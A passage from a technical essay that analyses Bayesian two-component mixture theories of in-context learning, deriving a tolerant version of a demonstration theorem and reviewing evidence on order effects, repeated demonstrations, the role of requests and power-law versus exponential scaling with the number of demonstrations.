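Wolf and colleagues also tried to measure the quantities in their theory, using Meta's Llama 2 13B and the personality trait of agreeableness. They estimated β at about 20, which means that an average sentence favours one component by a factor of nearly half a billion. They estimated β′, an upper limit on the same kind of divergence, at about 30, and σ², which limits how much the log ratio varies per sentence, at about 50.

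These numbers are uncertain because there is no natural way to extract the components of a real model. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they used stand-ins. For A they fine-tuned a copy of the chat model to show the opposite trait, and for B they used the chat model unchanged. But the unchanged model is supposed to be the whole mixture. In a true mixture, P(text) is never less than λ · A(text), so the log-likelihood ratio of A to the whole model can't exceed ln(1/λ). Wolf and colleagues put ln(1/λ) between 18 and 30. At 20 per sentence, the average ratio would exceed that limit after two sentences. In a separate measurement, the divergence between a fine-tuned copy and the chat model shrank as the text grew longer, which fits a mixture but not a constant β. It may be safer to read the 20 as a measure of how much fine-tuning changed the model.

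### A tolerant version of the theorem

None of these theories shows directly what happens to the exact theorem when its components are slightly sensitive to context. This is easy to work out. Keep the two components, the request-independence assumption and distinguishability as they were, but let a prefix change the log probability of any answer within a component by up to η. For both components, every prefix p, every query x and every answer y,

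e^(−η) ≤ A(y | p, x) / A(y | x) ≤ e^η

and the same for B. The exact theorem is the case η = 0.

Consider the evidence first. A demonstration that shows A's most likely answer used to add at least Δ to the log odds. In the worst case, the earlier text now lowers that answer's log probability under A by η and raises it under B by η. The demonstration still adds at least Δ − 2η, and the rest of the proof goes through as before. The mixture's average score is within ε of A's score after the same prefix once

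k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / (Δ − 2η)

provided that η is less than half of Δ.

The prefix may also have moved A's own score away from its value on the query alone. Let q be the probability that A originally gave to all the answers that the prefix makes more likely. Together those answers can gain at most q · (e^η − 1), and the remaining answers can lose at most (1 − q) · (1 − e^(−η)). The gain must equal the loss, so neither can exceed the smaller of these two limits. The smaller limit is greatest when the two are equal, which happens at q = 1/(1 + e^η), and this gives

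|S_A(p, x) − S_A(x)| ≤ (e^η − 1) / (e^η + 1)

The mixture's behaviour can therefore differ from A's behaviour given only the query by up to ε plus this amount. The table uses the previous section's values, with λ = 0.001, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05.

| η | Largest change in an answer's probability | Demonstrations needed | Extra miss that more demonstrations cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | 0 |
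| 0.1 | × 1.11 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | × 1.35 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | × 1.65 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | × 2.23 | 27 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | × 2.72 | no guarantee | 0.46 |

With η = 0.1, the number of demonstrations is still six, but the possible error doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. With η = 0.3, two more demonstrations are enough to bring the mixture to A, but A itself may have moved by 0.15, three times the tolerance the demonstrations were meant to achieve. Small departures from context-robustness therefore affect where the behaviour ends up more than how many demonstrations it takes to get there. The number of demonstrations becomes the bigger problem only when η approaches half of Δ.

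In practice, the contrast is probably sharper than the table suggests. The evidence falls by the full 2η only if earlier text pushes the two components in opposite directions. A French prefix would more plausibly make French more likely in both. If it raises the log probability of a French answer by 0.30 in B and 0.05 in A, the next French demonstration provides 0.25 less evidence, not the full 0.60. Changes shared by both components cancel out of the evidence but still affect the final behaviour.

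The size of the error also depends on how often the component shows the behaviour on the query alone. The worst case for η = 0.3 is a component that answers in French 43% of the time on the query alone and 57% after the prefix. A component that starts at 90% stays between 86.5% and 92.6%, because the prefix cannot change the share of answers in other languages by more than a factor of 1.35. The theory is therefore most reliable for behaviour that a component shows almost always or almost never. Demonstrations may work better for selecting a language than for setting an exact mix of two tones.

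Because η refers to whole answers, small shifts add up in long ones. If a prefix shifts the log probability of every token by 0.01 in the same direction, an answer of 100 tokens shifts by 1.0, which is too much when Δ is 2. For the evidence from the demonstrations, the shift per token must be less than half the evidence per token. The requirement for the final behaviour is weaker. If the score records only whether an answer is in French, the bound needs to hold only for the total probability of French answers and the total for all others. The wording of the answers can then change a great deal without affecting the miss. Anyone applying the theorem should therefore use separate values of η for the demonstrations' text and the behaviour of interest.

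The same reasoning quantifies the final behaviour under approximate independence. At the main theorem's limit of c₁ = 0.866, a prefix can change a component's average score by at most 0.07. This error is fairly small, but the bound depends on an assumption that a single repeated name can violate.

### The assumption in newer theories

Some recent work avoids the issue by predicting less. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) treat a model's outputs as a mixture of groups, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs, and place no restrictions on the distribution within each group. They consider cutting off the end of a text and letting the model write it again. A story about a cat will still be about a cat if little is missing, but may become one about a dog if the cut removes the first mention of the cat. Their theorem bounds the stretch of text over which the outcome becomes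 settled. It does not need context-robustness because it compares whole texts from different groups and does not have to predict how a group would answer the same query after a different prefix.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies how demonstrations can weaken safety training in models that accept images as well as text. It also makes the exact assumption, but it treats the evidence more flexibly. Each demonstration's contribution to the log odds depends on the demonstrations before it, and similar ones count for less because the formula subtracts a penalty for every pair. If the penalty is the same for all pairs, adding demonstrations eventually lowers the log odds. For example, if each demonstration adds 2 and each pair subtracts 0.5, the fifth demonstration adds nothing overall and the sixth reduces the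 total.

But the equation that turns the weights into behaviour is, in this reference's notation,

P(behaviour | prefix, query) = b + (a − b) · w

where w is the weight of component A after the prefix, and a and b are the probabilities of the behaviour within A and within B. Zhang and colleagues treat a and b as fixed for a given query and conclude that the behaviour depends on the prefix only through w, which requires context-robustness. So they relax the assumption for the evidence, where small departures cost little, and keep it in full for the final behaviour, where more demonstrations cannot make up for them.

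Evidence for the two-component picture comes from the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, recorded under differently composed prompts. Two clusters described the activations better than one, three or four did. This suggests that the model was in one of two broad conditions, but the clusters may instead reflect two broad kinds of prompt. The result also leaves open whether answers within a cluster change with the prefix, which they would not if a and b were fixed.

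## Tests of independence: order, repetition and the requests themselves

The exact theorem needs values for λ and Δ, which are hard to measure in a real model. But some consequences of its assumptions hold whatever those values are, and testing them only takes rearranging a prompt. Under request-independence and context-robustness, the log odds of A against B after k demonstrations are

ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ, where rᵢ = ln( A(yᵢ | xᵢ) / B(yᵢ | xᵢ) )

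A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the demonstrations should not change the model's answer to the query. A copy of a demonstration adds the same r again, so it should count as much as the original. A request matters only through the answer that follows it, so requests without answers should add nothing. A demonstration should also add nothing if both components would answer its request the same way.

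### Why order matters so much

Statisticians call a sequence of observations exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability. For independent flips of one coin, heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads. This stays true if someone first picks the coin at random from a bag, and the same reasoning covers a mixture of any number of context-robust components C₁, C₂ and so on:

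P(y₁, …, yₖ | x₁, …, xₖ) = Σⱼ λⱼ · Cⱼ(y₁ | x₁) · … · Cⱼ(yₖ | xₖ)

Reordering the demonstrations only reorders the factors in each product, so the products and their sum stay the same. Enough components can together imitate much of what looks like learning, but they can't produce order effects, however many there are.

De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, its distribution is a mixture of components, and within each component the observations are independent and identically distributed. The sequence has to be infinite. If someone draws two balls without replacement from an urn holding one red and one black ball, both orders are equally likely, but any mixture of independent, identically distributed draws that allows one ball of each color also allows two of the same color. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states that the theorem applies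 to a transformer only if the sequences it generates are exchangeable. Exchangeability is therefore a version of context-robustness that one can test without knowing what the components are.

An order effect shows that at least one of the two assumptions is false. If component A expects easy requests before hard ones, the order of the requests is evidence for or against A even though A's answers ignore earlier text. A plain list of coin flips contains no requests, so an order effect there means that context-robustness is false. A model that shows an order effect can still be a mixture that follows Bayes' rule, because some of its components may describe sequences with trends or streaks, in which order is informative.

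### Predictions that should not drift

Exchangeability also implies the martingale property: the average of a model's future predictions equals its present prediction. After one French demonstration, the example model from the first section answers in French 29.5% of the time. Suppose that it writes one more answer and then reads it back. If that answer is in French, the chance of French next time rises to 85.9%, and if it is in English, the chance falls to 5.9%. The average is

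0.295 × 0.859 + 0.705 × 0.059 = 0.295

The model has received no outside information, so its prediction should not change on average. A model that fails this test cannot be exchangeable, though one that passes might still be sensitive to order. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the martingale property without assuming exchangeability, because the property alone guarantees that a model's predictions converge as it reads more of its own answers.

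Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a list of observations, stated in the prompt that these were independent draws from one distribution, and let the model continue the list. The data came from three sources:

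- flips of a coin that came up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
- invented patient records stating whether each patient had a fever and a certain disease, which affected 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of those with one.

For the coins and the numbers, Falck and colleagues generated 200 continuations in each condition. One statistic compared the average of the first half of each continuation with the average of the second half, to detect drift. Another measured whether an observation resembled the next one more than later ones, as it would in a streaky sequence. Both should be zero on average. To allow for chance, they computed the same statistics for a standard Bayesian model and looked for values outside its 95% range.

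| Data | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Half the observed list | Mostly within the range, except GPT-4 for two of the three coins |
| Coin flips | Twice the observed list | More frequent violations |
| Coin flips (Llama 2 and Mistral only) | Ten times the observed list | Larger violations, with a steady drift towards 1 |
| Normal, mean −1 | Half the observed list | Clear violations in every model but GPT-3.5 |
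| Patient records (GPT models only) | Half the observed list | Violations in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 passed the test on normal data, but its numbers varied too little. Their variance was 0.71, whereas a Bayesian model with a known variance of 1 and an uncertain mean should produce numbers with a variance above 1.

A third statistic measured uncertainty. Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and recorded the spread of the middle half of the estimates. Under Bayesian inference, this spread should shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the observed list's length. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the list was short. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

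These results rule out exact exchangeability in the models tested, but they are weaker evidence about prompts with a few demonstrations. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed list for every continuation, so their two martingale statistics measure drift in text the model itself wrote, not the effect of demonstration order. They also point out that small errors build up in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, a 100-step continuation has a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

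All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two trained to follow instructions, generally did worst. This may be the finding most relevant to current models, since nearly every chatbot now has such training. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model on similar sequences improved its results, but it still didn't pass every check.

### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact exchangeability fails and ask how much the failure costs. They measure cost by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what came next. Let b be the prediction of an ideal Bayesian model, q the language model's prediction after one ordering of the demonstrations, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orderings. They prove that

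average of KL(b ‖ q) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The left side is the expected extra loss from using one ordering picked at random. On the right, J is the part of this loss that averaging over orderings would remove. It is never negative, and it is zero when order makes no difference.

They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, on lists of 256 coin flips. The extra loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger (after mixing in 1% of a uniform guess). Averaged over orderings, the predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies seen so far, especially after a few observations. But raw frequencies are a weak baseline because they give probability zero to anything that has not yet appeared. Adding one to every count fixes this, and the predictions were then about equally close to the Bayesian answer and the adjusted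 frequencies. Adding one is itself a Bayesian method, so we would expect this result if the models were approximately Bayesian.

Order effects can matter for steering even when log loss is low. Suppose the ideal chance of a French answer is 70%, and the model gives 80% after one ordering and 60% after the other. The average is right, and using a single ordering adds only 0.036 bits of log loss per answer, on average. But someone who needed French answers would notice the difference. Chlon and colleagues derive a limit on how much predictions can vary between orderings at a given log loss. At 0.020 bits, the limit still allows two random orderings to differ by about 17 percentage points (as a root mean square). So their argument supports using demonstrations to make good predictions on average, but it doesn't show that a particular prompt will produce a particular distribution of answers.

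The order of demonstrations had a smaller effect in practice on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Across 16 orders of eight demonstrations, the probability that the smaller Qwen model assigned to the correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The prediction averaged over these orders was wrong on 359 of 1,200 questions, and on 319 of those the model was wrong in every order.

Chlon and colleagues also traced much of the order effect to the way transformers track position. A transformer receives a number for each token's place in the text. When they restarted the numbering at every demonstration, without changing the words or the weights, the variance between orderings fell about 21-fold and the log loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. In another task, where the first demonstration had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A model that ignored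 order entirely would therefore do worse at tasks where order carries information, including most reading.

### How large order effects are now

The exact assumptions allow the choice of demonstrations to matter but not their order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of replacing them. They tested 15 models, from 0.5 billion parameters up to Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5-nano, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 percentage points across orders and 2.25 across sets. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of set. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so there seems to be no simple rule for ordering demonstrations well.

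Two points of accuracy on their 500 test questions is only about ten questions. But changes in opposite directions cancel in an accuracy score, so more answers than that may have changed. Some of the variation could also come from randomness in how the models generate answers. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a standard deviation across demonstration orders of about 11% of the average loss, on text classification and linear regression. It treats this as small enough to ignore, which was reasonable for finding which demonstrations help.

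Order effects of this size do not require much dependence on earlier text. In the tolerant version of the theorem, earlier text can change each demonstration's contribution to the log odds by up to 2η. The first demonstration has no earlier text, so the log odds for two orders of the same k demonstrations can differ by at most 4η(k − 1). With η = 0.1 and eight demonstrations, that limit is 2.8, enough for component A to have 20% of the weight in one order and 80% in another, even though an η of 0.1 barely affected the theorem's guarantees. The approximate theory therefore allows large order effects while the evidence does not strongly favor one component, but the differences should be small once the evidence for one component is overwhelming in every order.

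The data from Li and colleagues show little sign of this. The standard deviation across orders was 2.7 points both on a dataset with eight demonstrations per prompt and on one with 28. This is weak evidence, because the first dataset had four categories and the second had 14, so both had only two demonstrations per category.

Networks can learn to ignore order when it doesn't matter in their training data. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a transformer to make Bayesian predictions and found that shuffling the examples hardly changed the predictions, although the network's design did not guarantee this. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. The predictions barely changed in a task where people picked the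 odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent, but they did change in a task that based each offer on the person's previous answer. Order sensitivity in a general-purpose model may partly reflect training on text where order usually matters.

### Copies and fresh evidence

Under the exact assumptions, if a prompt shows the same question with the same French answer twice, the second copy adds as much evidence for French as the first, because within a context-robust component the answer is no more likely the second time. This is odd, since in ordinary text a repeated question very often gets the same answer again. If even the English component gave the repeated French answer a probability of 0.80, and the French component gave it 0.95, the second copy would add only 0.17 to the log odds, far less than the 3.81 that the first French answer added in the original example.

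Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, lengthened prompts either by repeating the existing demonstrations or by adding new ones. Their main model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, and their tasks were simple puzzles such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. Adding new demonstrations raised accuracy, while repeating existing ones left it largely unchanged.

Accuracy is a coarse measure for testing the prediction, which appears to fail clearly here. Repeating a set of demonstrations multiplies its total evidence, whichever component that evidence favours. If the set favours the wrong task, repetition should make the model more certain of that task. New demonstrations, unlike copies, can correct the mistake. Accuracy could therefore stay flat while the underlying probabilities changed considerably. Measuring the probability of each answer would distinguish a real failure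 of the prediction from a change that accuracy doesn't detect.

Other models do respond strongly to the number of items. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models, including Qwen3-8B, passages that bore on a disputed question. They presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the share of probability on the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, while expanding a single record from 40 words to 160 raised it by 3 to 30 points. In a control that kept the number of slots, the headings and the length in tokens the same, splitting the text still had a positive effect in all 16 comparisons.

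*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim could reverse which source a model sided with, and that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this. The result may differ from the letter puzzles because several records making the same claim can look like several sources in agreement, whereas a second copy of "a becomes b" adds nothing to what the first one showed about the rule. If so, the evidence an item provides depends on how it relates to the other items, which a sum of separate terms cannot represent. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility taught models to disregard repetition, so this behaviour also depends on training.

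### What the requests reveal

Request-independence leaves only the answers as evidence, whereas Xie and colleagues' theory counts every token of a demonstration, including those in the request.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested which features of demonstrations helped. The study used six language models, including GPT-3, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Most prompts contained 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by at most about 5 percentage points. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences from another collection lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested. When the models predicted labels directly, using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points.

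Reweighting easily explains the results for random labels. If one component answers with "positive" or "negative" and the others write free text, even a wrong label is strong evidence for that component. The results for unrelated inputs fit request-independence less well, since the inputs apparently helped to show which task was intended. The assumption could still hold if a label attached to an unrelated sentence is less typical of the right component, and so weaker evidence for it. In the same study, demonstrations without labels were overall no better than no demonstrations. Request-independence predicts this, but removing the labels also destroyed the format, so it is not a clean test.

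These are measurements of models from 2022 and earlier. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that later work found larger models can learn a new mapping from the labels they see. In their own experiments, they kept every label correct and changed the inputs. They took 32 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and edited some of them to change their sentiment. For example, "I can say" that a film is wonderful became "I can't say" that it is wonderful, so its label changed from positive to negative. An instruction in every prompt stated the task. They tested the models on unedited reviews and averaged the results over 100 random selections.

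Llama 2 7B's score fell from 96.4% with no edited demonstrations to 56.9% with all 32 edited, although every demonstration was still correct. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the inputs with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east, did much less harm, so a confusing prompt alone does not explain the drop. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models, both from 2026, were almost unaffected.

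In a harder test, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts in a shuffled order to eight demonstrations of logical reasoning. On the hardest problems they report for these models, editing all eight demonstrations lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 74.5% to 67.6%, but Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

The fall in accuracy on film reviews does not by itself refute the exact assumptions if there are more than two components. Suppose one component labels reviews by the sentiment word ("wonderful"), one by the meaning of the whole sentence, and one by the opposite of the sentiment word, with weights of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two are right on unedited reviews, so the model does well. Edited demonstrations reduce the first component's weight almost to zero, because it would have given the wrong labels. The other two agree on every edited sentence, so their weights stay equal. Accuracy on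 unedited reviews then falls towards 50%, even though no component has changed and the requests carry no evidence of their own.

However, that mixture also predicts a quick recovery when a few demonstrations are left unedited. If each unedited one favours the meaning component over the opposite-word component by 20 to 1, four of them do so by 160,000 to 1, and accuracy should return almost to normal. With four unedited demonstrations out of 32, in random positions, Llama 2 7B reached only 72.9%. Weaker evidence per demonstration might account for this, but it could not explain why the positions mattered:

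| Position of the 28 edited demonstrations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9% | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| First 28 | 70.1% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| Middle 28 | 61.0% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Last 28 | 58.1% | 92.8% | 98.9% |

Every row has the same number of edited and unedited demonstrations, so under the exact assumptions the results should differ between rows only because the edits affected different sentences. Llama 2 7B did worst when the edited demonstrations were nearest the query. The other two models did better with the edited demonstrations last than first. Giving later demonstrations more weight in the sum would therefore improve the theory's fit to Llama 2 7B but worsen its fit to the other two.

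The simplest case is a demonstration that every component would answer alike, which should have no effect. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* confirms this in a controlled setting, where the evidence stayed at exactly zero when no demonstration could identify the task. In the same setting, small trained transformers identified the task faster as the share of informative demonstrations rose. Results for open chat models are less clear-cut. In a study of safety training, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) found that harmless examples shifted behaviour in different directions in different models, and that later examples had more influence.

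## How the effect grows with the number of demonstrations

If every demonstration adds the same amount, Δ, to the log odds, the exact assumptions predict how the weight of component A should grow with the number of demonstrations, k:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L + kΔ))), where L = ln(λ / (1 − λ))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve. With λ = 0.001 and weak demonstrations (Δ = 0.1), the weight of A is 2% after 30 demonstrations, 29% after 60, 89% after 90 and 99% after 120. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/Δ demonstrations, or 44 here. A smaller starting weight λ delays the climb without changing its steepness, which depends only on Δ.

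Past the middle of the curve, the remaining gap, 1 − w, is close to e^(−L) · e^(−kΔ). It therefore decays exponentially, with each further demonstration multiplying it by e^(−Δ). With Δ = 0.1, each demonstration removes about a tenth of the remaining gap.

Experiments on real models have often found a power law instead, in which the gap is C · k^(−α) for constants C and α. The gap then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of demonstrations doubles. The table compares an exponential with the power law that matches it at the first two points.

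| Demonstrations | Exponential gap, e^(−0.1k) | Power-law gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| 16 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 32 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| 64 | 0.0017 | 0.041 |
| 128 | 0.000003 | 0.018 |

If both axes are logarithmic, the power law is a straight line with slope −α, while the exponential curves downward ever more steeply. If only the gap is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the exponential is a straight line and the power law flattens out.

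Many studies plot the negative log-likelihood of the right answer, −ln P(answer), instead of the gap. If B almost never gives that answer, the mixture predicts that the negative log-likelihood exceeds its final value by ln(1 + e^(−(L + kΔ))). This excess falls by about Δ per demonstration until the middle of the S-curve, then decays exponentially. On a log-log plot it starts nearly flat and then falls steeply, so it does not look like a power law either.

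### Power laws in question answering

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied how long prompts full of demonstrations can weaken safety training, and checked whether ordinary tasks follow the same kind of curve. This check used the base version of Claude 2.0, from 2023, and six question sets: LogiQA (logical reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK (true or false statements about well-known things). On all six, the negative log-likelihood fell roughly as C · k^(−α) + K, where k is the number of demonstrations and K is the value approached as k grows.

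A plain power law is infinite at k = 0, so it cannot describe a model that gives the correct answer some probability without demonstrations. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a bounded version, C · (1 + k/n_c)^(−α) + K, which levels off when k is much smaller than n_c. Its extra parameter alone would make it fit somewhat better. But on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it accurately described models of several sizes with a single value of α. Larger models started from a better level and improved at the same rate.

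These measurements are of old models. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that performance kept rising with thousands of demonstrations on many datasets with a large number of possible labels. Later results are less uniform. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), increasing the number of demonstrations from 8 to 512 improved OpenAI's o3-mini by only about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by 4.7%, while a model with extra training for such prompts gained over 15%. o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512 demonstrations. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports steady gains from 4 to 128 demonstrations on open-ended tasks, possibly because their longer answers contain more information. Of the models tested on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was the best with 4 demonstrations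 and the worst with 128.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes prompts in which adding demonstrations first improved performance, then reduced it below that of a prompt with none. Neither a power law nor an exponential allows for this. The exact two-component theory also rules it out if the demonstrations are random draws from A, because the average weight of A then cannot fall as their number grows, so behaviour that is more common in A than in B cannot become rarer on average. A late decline suggests that the long prompt has made the components worse at answering, which context-robustness rules out.

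### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

If reweighting really drives the improvement, a curve derived from Bayes' rule ought to fit at least as well as a power law. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one and compared them. Their derivation assumes that the prompt repeats one identical demonstration k times. Let a and b be the probabilities that components A and B give to its answer. The probability of getting the same answer again is

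P(k) = (λ · a^(Kk+1) + (1 − λ) · b^(Kk+1)) / (λ · a^(Kk) + (1 − λ) · b^(Kk))

The first case is K = 1 (this K is unrelated to the K in the power law). The denominator is then the probability that the mixture assigns to the k answers already in the context: λ · a^k from component A plus (1 − λ) · b^k from component B. In the numerator, each term has one more factor of a or b, for the next answer. As k grows, the term with the larger of a and b dominates, so if a > b, the curve rises towards a, starting near b when λ is small. With the values from the French example, the formula gives the same percentages as before.

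The efficiency coefficient K multiplies the number of demonstrations, so at K = 0.1, ten demonstrations have the same effect as one at K = 1. Arora and colleagues added K because a demonstration consists of many tokens, and some demonstrations are more informative than others. The evidence per demonstration becomes K · ln(a/b).

If a and b refer to whole answers, the exact assumptions require K to be 1. A larger value could mean that the requests also carry evidence, contrary to request-independence, while a smaller value could mean that the demonstrations partly repeat one another's evidence, contrary to context-robustness. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted K on CREAK was 0.40 before instruction training and 0.22 after it, and on LogiQA it was 0.03 before and 1.54 after. These values don't support firm conclusions, because real demonstrations are not identical copies and the speed of the climb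 depends only on K · ln(a/b), so an error in the estimate of b also changes K.

K stretches or compresses the curve horizontally without changing its shape. The final approach to *a* is still exponential, so the law remains a distinct alternative to the power law.

Arora and colleagues first compared the laws on GINC, a synthetic dataset from Xie and colleagues, using new networks of 3 to 16 layers. The logistic law in the table is an S-curve in ln k with no basis in Bayes' rule. Errors are root-mean-square, as a percentage of the average probability. The last three columns show how well each law predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning, averaged over five network sizes.

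| Law | Fitted to the whole curve | Predicted from the first 5% | From the first 10% | From the first 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Power | 2.7% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Bounded power | 2.7% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 3.5% |

The Bayesian law predicted best from the first 5% of a curve, but from the first 10% the power law did as well. This version of the Bayesian law ties several parameters together, and without the ties its error from the first 5% was 18.2%, the worst of all. The fitted parameters were sensible, though. The starting weights were roughly equal, as they should be for an equal mixture of five components, and K rose with the length of the demonstrations.

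Even though GINC is a mixture, the power law described the networks' curves as well as the Bayesian law did. A good power-law fit on a real model is therefore weak evidence about whether that model is a mixture.

The ordinary tasks for the seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, were CREAK and LogiQA. The power law had a slightly lower error on CREAK for every model, by about 0.2 percentage points on average. On LogiQA the two laws had nearly the same error, about 12%. For Llama 3.1 8B, all four laws had the same error on LogiQA to four decimal places, which suggests that most of the error was noise that no smooth curve could fit. Arora and colleagues conclude that the data are compatible with Bayesian reweighting but do not establish it.

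### How independent demonstrations can produce a power law

A published curve is normally an average over many prompts, and an average of exponentials need not be exponential. Suppose that a benchmark combines many tasks, each with its own Δ. Let Δ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with shape s and scale θ. Its mean is sθ, and a smaller s puts more of the tasks near zero. The average gap, leaving out constant factors, is then

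average of e^(−kΔ) = ∫ e^(−kΔ) · Δ^(s−1) · e^(−Δ/θ) / (Γ(s) · θ^s) dΔ = (1 + θk)^(−s)

The integral runs over all positive Δ, and Γ(s) is the constant that makes the distribution add up to 1. The result has the same form as Anil and colleagues' bounded power law, with α = s and n_c = 1/θ. The average over this benchmark follows a power law even though each task follows an exact exponential.

If s = 1 and θ = 1, the mean Δ is 1, and the average gap after nine demonstrations is 10%. A task with Δ = 1 would have a gap of only 0.01% at that point, so the average comes almost entirely from tasks with weak evidence. When each task is weighted by its remaining gap, the mean Δ has fallen from 1 to 0.1.

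In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this effect when a model makes repeated independent attempts at a problem. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems followed a power law. They also proved that, apart from technical details, the average follows a power law with exponent s exactly when the density of the problems' success rates near zero is proportional to the rate raised to the power s − 1. The gamma distribution has this property too. The same mathematics applies to any average of exponentials, although their data are not about demonstrations.

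The argument holds only if differences in Δ persist through a whole prompt. If the evidence varies independently between demonstrations, the average of e^(−(r₁ + … + rₖ)) is a product of k equal factors, so it is again exponential in k. This makes the argument harder to apply to a single question set such as CREAK, where each prompt is a random selection from one pool. Differences between queries do not provide the required variation either if there are only two components, because all queries then share the same weight w. A query can change the size of the gap but not how fast it shrinks.

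With more than two components, the effect can grow faster for some queries than for others. One query may depend on a distinction that nearly every demonstration settles, while another depends on one that few demonstrations address. This seems plausible for real question sets, but it abandons the simple two-distribution model.

A large enough family of components can produce a power law without any averaging over tasks. Suppose that each component is a coin with a fixed bias, that all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, and that the coin in use always lands heads. After k heads, the probability of another is

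(k + 1) / (k + 2)

The gap is 1/(k + 2), a power law with exponent 1, even though each flip of a given coin is independent of its earlier flips. The gap shrinks this slowly because, for any k, some coins have a bias so close to 1 that the data are only weak evidence against them.

Both examples violate distinguishability, since the evidence per demonstration has no fixed minimum Δ. If distinguishability and the independence assumptions hold, the gap must shrink at least as fast as e^(−kΔ), which eventually falls below any power law. An indefinite power law would therefore refute a fixed minimum Δ, but not independence.

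### Diminishing evidence and how to detect it

Dependence between demonstrations can also produce a power law. If the k-th demonstration adds s/k to the log odds, the total grows like s · ln k and the gap shrinks like k^(−s). Wolf and colleagues' relaxed condition allows the evidence from each demonstration to decay like 1/k. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models the total evidence as growing like k^(1−α) instead of k, which gives a curve between an exponential and a power law.

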